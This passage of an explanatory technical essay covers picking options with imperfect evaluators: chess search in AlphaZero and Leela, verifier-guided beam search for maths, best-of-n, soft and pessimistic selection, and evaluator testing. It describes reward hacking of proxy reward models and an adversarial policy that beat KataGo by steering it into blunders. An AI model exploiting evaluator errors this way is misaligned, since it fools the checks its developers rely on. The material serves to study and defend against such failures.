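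Beal also proposed a way to decide when a score is reliable enough. A program using "consistency search" keeps looking ahead until a position's direct score agrees with the score obtained by looking one move further. If positions can only be won or lost, and each score is independently wrong with probability p, both are wrong with probability p², which is 0.25% when p is 5%. The scores come from the same evaluator, so their errors probably aren't independent and the real improvement should be smaller. Chess programs that search all captures before counting the pieces do something similar.

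AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing itself, divides the work between two outputs of one neural network. The policy output gives each move a probability, and the value output scores positions. The search repeatedly works its way down the tree, each time following the move with the highest

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions examined after the move, and P is the policy's probability for the move. N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has not yet examined much. The program then usually plays the move it has visited most.

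Averaging reduces the effect of a single error. If one of 100 positions examined after a move is overrated by 2.3 pawns, the average rises by only 0.023, while a maximum could rise by the full 2.3. But an average can hide a good reply by the opponent. If nine replies leave the player half a pawn ahead and a tenth leaves them three pawns behind, the plain average is +0.15, although the opponent's best reply makes the move worth −3. The search has to visit the tenth reply much more often than the others before the average comes close to −3.

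The policy works somewhat like a filter because a move with a very low probability gets few visits. But there is no fixed threshold, and no limit on how much the search can raise a move's probability. A move that the policy gives a 1% chance can still receive most of the visits if its value output is high enough.

### Leela's mistakes in solved endgames

Researchers can check such a program against perfect play in endgames with few pieces, because computers have worked out the correct result of every position. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) did this in *On the Road to Perfection?* with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They tested all the won and drawn positions with three or four pieces in which a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

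They compared the policy's first choice with the move chosen after 400 search passes, for both an early network and a much stronger one from 2021. The table combines their results for the six types of four-piece endgame, about 20.6 million positions in total.

| Network | Mistakes by the policy alone | Mistakes after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

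Search removed more than 90% of the weak network's mistakes and more than 98% of the strong network's. Training mattered more here than 400 passes of search, since the strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the weak network with it.

In some positions, however, search overrode a correct policy. In one of them, the policy gave 35.6% to a winning pawn move and 34.8% to a king move that only draws. The value output scored the king move higher, 0.146 to 0.105, and the program at first chose it. The search settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 passes. In another position, both outputs favoured a drawing move, and the program needed about 12,000 passes to find a win.

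In these cases, search chose worse than the base policy's first preference. They must be rare for the strong network, which made only 714 mistakes in total after searching. Even if the policy had been right in all 714 positions, search would have corrected about 67 mistakes for each one it introduced. Haque and colleagues conclude that a small search can hurt when the value output is badly wrong, and that deeper search eventually fixed this in the endgames they examined.

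The balance may be worse for other programs. A user, avewright, shared *Chess Transformer 437M*, a chess network with an estimated rating of about 1950, on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. According to the accompanying notes, weak search settings lowered its rating compared with playing the policy's first choice. The notes give no figures for the loss, so this evidence is only anecdotal.

The chess evidence on selection and filtering is indirect. Haque and colleagues compared a policy with a search, and ChessBench compared networks that all played their top choice. Neither experiment used one evaluator's scores both to select moves and to veto them.

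### An opponent who looks for the errors

An opponent can also search for a chess or Go program's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it did not play Go well in general. It won by leading KataGo into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, and human experts were able to copy the method.

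An error that is rare in ordinary games can therefore decide nearly every game against such an opponent. A filter's 1/q bound would help little here, because it limits the harm relative to the base policy in the current position, and the opponent can choose positions where the base policy is bad too.

### Pruning unfinished answers

Developers of language models use similar searches to solve maths problems. A verifier scores unfinished answers as well as complete ones so that the program can drop unpromising attempts early.

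Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested beam search in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. In beam search, the program writes several possible first steps, keeps the highest-scored ones, writes several continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. In their main comparison, it kept one candidate in eight at every step. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters each and two kinds of verifier. One kind estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

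They compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates the same number of complete solutions without pruning. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The table shows beam search's lead in percentage points for one of the models, DeepSeekMath 7B, on problems from the MATH dataset. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

| Verifier judges | Complete solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
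|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Chance of a right answer | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Whether each step is correct | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Whether each step is correct | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Beam search was clearly better when the program produced one solution, but clearly worse when it produced 32. It did worse despite using more computing time per complete solution, since it wrote about eight candidates for every one it kept. Its disadvantage was even larger when the researchers trained the models only on easier problems and tested them on the hardest ones.

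Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures to the verifier. When estimates of the chance of success guided the search, 77% to 89% of failed searches had at some step produced one or more promising partial solutions and then discarded them all. They counted a partial solution as promising if at least one of several attempts to complete it gave the right answer.

Such losses add up because the program prunes at every step. If it keeps at least one promising partial solution 97% of the time at each of ten steps, it still loses all of them on 26% of problems. The surviving solutions also often share their opening steps, so 32 of them may contain far fewer independent attempts. Repeated sampling keeps all its attempts, including those the verifier would have misjudged.

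The result doesn't show that beam search gives worse final answers when there are many candidates. Coverage measures whether at least one of the 32 solutions from repeated sampling is right, but someone still has to identify it, and a poor verifier might fail at that too. With a single solution there is nothing to choose, so beam search's advantage there is a gain in accuracy.

### Small errors in a long answer

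Errors can accumulate even if the program never takes a maximum. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse a gentler method that draws each step at random, with a probability proportional to

base policy's probability × verifier's score

If the scores were exact, this would produce complete answers in the right proportions. Rohatgi and colleagues show how inexact scores prevent this, using a language with three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*. The base policy picks letters uniformly, and any answer without a *c* is correct. The verifier overrates partial answers by a small factor when they end in *a*, and is otherwise accurate.

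If it overrates them by 10%, the program writes the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In an answer of 100 letters, the excess is about half of the usual random variation in the number of a's. In an answer of 10,000 letters, it is nearly five times the usual variation for that length, so almost every answer contains noticeably too many a's. The answers are still correct, because none contains a c. The error reduces their variety, which would matter more if some correct answers were better than others.

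In a second example, the verifier's scores are always one step late. They don't help the program choose the current step, so it does no better than the base policy. But they show whether the previous step was good, which is useful if the program can go back.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose a method, called VGB, that can erase steps as well as add them. At each point, the program chooses at random among the possible next steps and erasing the last step, using these weights:

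- Adding a step: the base policy's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the longer answer.
- Erasing the last step: the verifier's score for the current answer.

If the verifier overrates a partial answer, the program moves to it too often, but is also more likely to leave it by erasing the last step. In the long run these effects cancel, so each complete answer appears in proportion to its probability under the base policy times its final score. Errors in scoring partial answers affect only how long the process takes.

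This guarantee requires exact scores for complete answers and a limit on the size of the verifier's errors on partial ones. If the verifier overrates a bad complete answer, backtracking won't correct that. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for cases where the final scores are inexact and the errors are small only on average. Even when the stronger guarantee applies, the search is slow. The time the basic version takes to complete an answer grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, although a simple change reduces this to the square.

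The experiments were small. On sequences of matching brackets, VGB had a better combination of accuracy and variety than versions of best-of-n and rejection sampling that worked on short blocks of text. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer to the correct distribution of lengths than the method without backtracking, but showed no clear advantage on the types of data in the tests. The researchers stopped at the first complete answer instead of running for the full time, which can bias the results. VGB also generally needed more computation, so these tests support the idea of backtracking but don't show that it is worth the extra computation for long reasoning.

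## Rules between filtering and selection

Filtering does not use the evaluator's ranking of the options that pass, while selection relies on it completely. Developers can also combine the two, or use rules that favour high scores without always taking the highest. These rules guard against different errors, and each takes more computing time, needs labelled data or misses some good options.

### Cheap checks before ranking

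In the eight-move position, filtering by the evaluator's own scores and then playing the top-scored move that passes still leads to H, because H has the highest score. The filter needs a check that makes different mistakes from the evaluator. A short search that found the opponent's capture would reject H, leaving A as the top-scored move.

In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested this order on computer programs and called it staged verification. A language model wrote 128 programs for each problem. A fast check ran every program on the first ten tests in the problem's test suite and removed those that failed, then a reward model ranked the rest. A program counted as correct if it passed the whole suite. The table gives the accuracy of the program chosen from 64 candidates, and the speed on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

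| Rule | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 6.3% | 81.4% | 69.7% | 23 |
| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.1% | 90.1% | 86.6% | 66 |
| Ten tests, then most common program | 17.1% | 92.5% | 86.1% | 121 |
| Full test suite | 20.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 3 |

Testing first made the process more accurate and faster, since the ten tests removed at least 90% of the CodeContests programs before the reward model scored them. But most of the benefit came from the tests. Taking the most common surviving program was nearly as accurate as using the reward model on two of the benchmarks and more accurate on HumanEval. Checks for syntax and style errors removed only 1–3% of programs and hardly changed the results.

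The reward model tended to miss small bugs that leave a program looking normal. In Python, for example, ordinary division and whole-number division differ by one character. Using the wrong one was about as common among the 16 programs the reward model ranked highest (3.4%) as among all the programs (2.9%). The programs removed by tests had an average rank of 65 out of 128, which the researchers take as a sign that the reward model ranked them too high. This is weaker evidence, because when tests remove nearly every program, the average rank of those removed has to be close to the middle.

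The conditions were unusually favourable because the ten tests came from the suite that defined correctness, so they could not reject a correct program except through a timeout. Most filters will reject some correct programs. The 1/q limit also no longer applies once the programs that pass are ranked.

### Letting past behaviour limit the options

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try anything new. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among all possible next actions, including actions that don't appear in the record. The evaluator has no data on those actions, so it is likely to make some of its largest errors on them.

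Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) limits the options before the evaluator ranks them, as staged verification does, but it limits them using past behaviour instead of tests. It fits a model to the recorded actions, draws several candidates from that model, adjusts them slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Expected-max Q-learning (EMaQ) leaves out the adjustments and takes the highest-scored of N draws, so it is best-of-n repeated at every step. With N = 1 it imitates the recorded behaviour, and as N grows it approaches maximisation over every action the behaviour model could propose.

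Maximisation bias also builds up faster as N grows. In the earlier Q-learning example, three steps, each with four equally good actions, produced a total bias of 3.09. The bias would be zero with one draw per step, 1.7 with two different actions per step, and 4.6 with ten.

A chess program could apply the same idea by ignoring moves that the base policy rarely proposes. Take the base policy that proposes A, B and C 30% of the time each and the other five moves, including H, 2% each. If the program excludes every move below 5%, the evaluator chooses A from the remaining three. The evaluator would still choose H if the recorded players had often blundered into it. The program would also never play an excellent move that those players had overlooked.

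### Combining scores with votes

When several draws can lead to the same answer, their agreement provides information that the evaluator's score does not. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this agreement to choose among 32 solutions per question from a 32-billion-parameter language model.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
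|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Most common answer | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Top-scored solution | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Answer with the highest total score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score minus a penalty for rarity | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On the AIME questions, selection did much better than a random draw but worse than choosing the most common answer, which needs no evaluator. Comparing selection only with a random draw would have made it look like a success.

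The last two rules combine the evaluator with the vote. The final one gives each answer its average score minus

0.5 × ln N / (k + 1)

where N is the number of solutions and k is how many of them reached that answer. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times. If scores run from 0 to 1, a lone answer has to outscore the common one by 0.76 to win. This guards against an isolated wrong answer with a very high score.

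Running the verifier took only about 2% as much computation as writing the solutions. But the method needs answers that a program can group, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and it won't help if most of the solutions make the same mistake.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n options and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the option's score. If λ is zero, each draw is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows, the rule approaches best-of-n. The table applies this rule to the full list of eight moves.

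| λ | 0 | 1.2 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing H | 13% | 33% | 52% | 93% | 100% |
| Average value, in pawns | −1.26 | −0.28 | −0.54 | −1.36 | −1.50 |

The best setting, about 1.2, does much better than selection, but it does worse than the filter (−0.03) because it still makes H more likely than any other move. Its performance also depends on how much the evaluator overrates H. If the error were 20 pawns, soft best-of-n would pick H almost every time at this setting, while the filter would do exactly as well as before.

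Replacing the scores with their quantiles, from 0 to 1, removes that weakness. With many draws, the top-scored option becomes λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) times as likely as under the base policy. For λ = 5 this factor is about 5, the same limit as for a filter with a 20% pass rate. More draws don't raise the factor further, although they would under best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues designed an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the best λ from a sample of options with known scores and true values. Raising λ makes the rule more likely to pick higher-ranked options, which helps as long as rank and true value tend to rise together among the options it currently picks. HedgeTune therefore converts the scores to quantiles and searches for the λ at which the covariance of rank and true value is zero. It can also find the best n for best-of-n.

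The same algorithm can tune best-of-Poisson, a variant in which the number of draws is random. Khalaf and colleagues show that it comes very close to the best possible trade-off between average score and KL divergence, with only one setting to choose. It is no safer than best-of-n against a rare exploit at the top of the ranking, because it multiplies the exploit's probability by the average number of draws.

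HedgeTune relies on the theorem that true value has at most one turning point, but true value sometimes has more. In the earlier example where accuracy rose, fell and rose again, the search might stop at the low point near 25 candidates. Plotting the whole curve would avoid this.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the evaluator's ranking of its top 5% of answers and left the rest accurate. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best λ achieved roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where the true reward from best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, tuned soft selection reached the peak and stayed there. Where the scores were misleading throughout, the best λ was zero, so the evaluator was not worth using.

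Because the peak was the same, soft selection mostly protected the developer from choosing too large an n. A well-chosen n would have done about as well, and labels are needed both to find that n and to tune soft selection. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting the labels once, from a stronger judge that would be too expensive for everyday use.

### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic rules give a high score less weight when there is reason to doubt it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed one after proving how badly best-of-n can do when the only known fact about the evaluator is its average squared error, ε², over the base policy's options. They compare it with a better policy that proposes good options more often. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the scores, the regret of best-of-n is at most

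C/n + √n × ε

C measures how much more often the better policy proposes its options than the base policy does. The first term shrinks with more draws because a good option is more likely to turn up.

The second term grows because best-of-n can make any option up to n times as likely. The average squared error of the chosen option is then at most nε², so its average error is at most √n × ε. In the eight-move position, ε is 0.82 pawns, and selection from the full list makes H eight times as likely. The bound is √8 × 0.82, or about 2.3 pawns, which is H's actual error.

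Huang and colleagues also prove that for any n there are evaluators for which the loss is about this large. Even with the best n, the worst-case regret of best-of-n shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 0.046 compared with 0.01, ignoring constant factors. These results are for the least favourable errors, but extra candidates never do harm when errors are independent and Gaussian.

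Their alternative maximises the average score minus a penalty on chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The solution gives each option the probability

π(a) = b(a) × max(0, (s(a) − c) / β)

where b(a) is its base probability, β sets the strength of the penalty, and c is whatever cutoff makes the probabilities add up to 1. Options below c have no chance, as under a filter. Above c, an option's weight rises in a straight line with its score, which is much gentler than soft selection's exponential.

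If β is 0.5 in the eight-move position, the cutoff is −0.5. The rule plays A 25% of the time, B 22.5%, C 20% and H 32.5%, for an average of about −0.17 pawns. That is better than soft selection at its best but slightly worse than the filter.

A language model can produce far too many answers to list, so Huang and colleagues approximate the rule by rejection sampling:

1. Draw n options and find the cutoff at which their average weight, max(0, (s − c)/β), is 1.
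2. Draw again, accepting each option with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible.
3. Return the first accepted option, or one further draw if nothing passes.

If R is the range of the scores, this takes on the order of R/β draws. Doing the same with a KL penalty can take e^(R/β). When R/β is 10, this method takes about ten draws and the KL penalty can take about 22,000, again before constants. The guarantee also doesn't weaken as the number of draws grows. But β is hard to choose because its ideal value depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

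Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic rule, at its best β, with best-of-8,192. They used a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, on three sets of questions with four reward models. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, though many of the differences could have been chance. Its clearest advantage was on school maths with the weakest reward model. There, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%, an increase within the margin of error.

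That comparison favours pessimism because the researchers tuned β but not n. Their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, which they offer as a reason for the small gains. They expect a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, but have not tested this.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* applies pessimism to training. It considers every possible true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy, and looks for the policy that does best against the worst of them. If g is the policy's gain in score over the base policy, its true gain, also in standard deviations, is at least

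r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This improves on Laidlaw's bound. For best-of-16 at a correlation of 0.5, it lowers the guaranteed limit on the loss from 1.13 standard deviations to 0.88. The limit is still very cautious, since a Gaussian evaluator with the same correlation would gain 0.88 standard deviations. The method requires an estimate of r, and setting it too high would make the guarantee false.

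### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The chi-squared penalty treats every departure from the base policy alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues argue that this is too conservative, and instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base policy. The prediction should be accurate for similar answers and poor for unusual ones. The rule then selects the answer with the highest

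score − λ × squared prediction error

Training the predictor requires questions but no correct answers. Scoring an answer takes two extra network passes, which can run in parallel with the reward model. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates. BIG-Bench Hard is a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K.

| Answer chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
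|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar-looking answer without the reward model was most accurate. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward model to the penalty gained less than a point. The penalty seems to be a useful score on its own, so these results are only partly evidence about repairing a reward model.

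One of the paper's examples suggests a simpler explanation for some of the gain. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. That answer also didn't give its final result in the required format. If much of the benefit comes from rejecting badly formatted answers, a quick format check before ranking might achieve the same thing.

Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but led to worse choices, with 78–80% accuracy at 512 candidates compared with 81–82% for small predictors. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well, so they could no longer be used to distinguish those answers from familiar ones.

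Caution guards against errors on unusual options, but not against mistakes the base policy makes regularly, since answers containing them look familiar. It also penalises good options that are unusual, so a chess program using it might avoid a rare but winning sacrifice.

### Adapting to the tail and limiting n

Best-of-Tails, a rule proposed in 2026, estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and uses the estimate to choose a point between best-of-n and pessimistic selection, according to Gui and colleagues. The estimate needs no labels, which helps when true values are hard to obtain. But a heavy tail can come from very large errors or from a few exceptionally good options, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. In Gui and colleagues' own data, the spread of the highest scores poorly predicted where selection would fail.

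Their alternative uses labelled answers to decide whether to cap n. It checks on half the questions whether the four top-scored answers are worse than the average answer. If they are, it caps n at the value that worked best on those questions, then tests on the other half whether the cap helps. Otherwise it leaves n alone.

In the earlier results, the top four answers were worse than average in six of the 65 pairings. In those six, accuracy fell an average of 9.3 percentage points from its peak when the reward model chose from all 32 answers. A perfect cap would recover all of that loss, a large gain for those few evaluators. It would hardly matter for the rest, so the six gains would raise the average over all 65 pairings by only 0.9 points.

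Gui and colleagues report that the cap performed about as well as soft best-of-n. The cap also saves computation and shows which evaluator is at fault on which task. If the best n is 1, the developer should not use that evaluator to select options for that task.

### Testing an evaluator before use

A developer can compare these rules on a single set of labelled options:

1. Collect decisions like those the evaluator will face. For each one, draw at least as many options as the intended n, and record the base policy's first preference.
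2. Score every option with the evaluator, and get its true value from a reference engine or another check that does not share the evaluator's errors.
3. Rank the options within each decision and plot Q(u), the average true value at each score quantile, paying most attention to the top.
4. Calculate the average true value under selection, a filter and a veto at the intended n, using the fallback that the real system would use. Compare each with the base policy's first preference.
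5. Choose the rule, threshold and n on half of the decisions, and check them on the other half.

Step 4 needs no further sampling. If a decision has m labelled options, the one with the i-th highest score wins a random draw of n of them with probability

C(m − i, n − 1) / C(m, n)

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n options from m. Orlanski and colleagues use this formula to measure best-of-n. With 32 options and n = 4, the top-scored option wins one time in eight. Multiplying each option's true value by its probability of winning and adding up the results gives the value of selection for that decision.

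The shape of Q(u) suggests which rule to try. If the curve rises all the way to the top, selection is reasonable. If it rises and then drops at the top, a filter, a smaller n or soft selection may keep most of the gain. If it is flat or falling throughout, the evaluator is not helping. Even a rising curve does not justify selection if the base policy's first preference is better than the top-scored option, and in that case a veto is the natural rule to test.

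Gui and colleagues also recommend plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the share of poor options that score above each level. The line falls more and more steeply if the errors are Gaussian, becomes straight if they are Laplace, and flattens out if they are heavy-tailed.

When testing a rule, the number of decisions matters more than the number of options, because options within one decision are not independent tests. Suppose the difference in value between the selected option and the first preference has a standard deviation of one pawn across positions. With 500 positions, the 95% interval is about 0.09 pawns either side of the average, so the test could not reliably detect an average loss of 0.05 pawns.

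The developer should repeat the whole test whenever the base policy changes, and reset any threshold at the same time.

No finite sample can rule out a rare fault. Suppose a test of 500 decisions with 32 options each finds no exploits among the 16,000 options. If exploits occur independently, they could still make up as much as about 0.019% of the base policy's proposals (the upper 95% limit, roughly 3 divided by the sample size). At that rate, at least one exploit would appear in 0.6% of decisions with 32 options and 17% of decisions with 1,000. This is why Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of options tested.

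Exploits may also cluster in particular situations. The relevant sample size is then 500 positions, and up to 0.6% of decisions could be of a kind the test never included. If the evaluator gives away a queen, worth about nine pawns, in one position in 1,000, a test on 500 positions has a 61% chance of missing the error.
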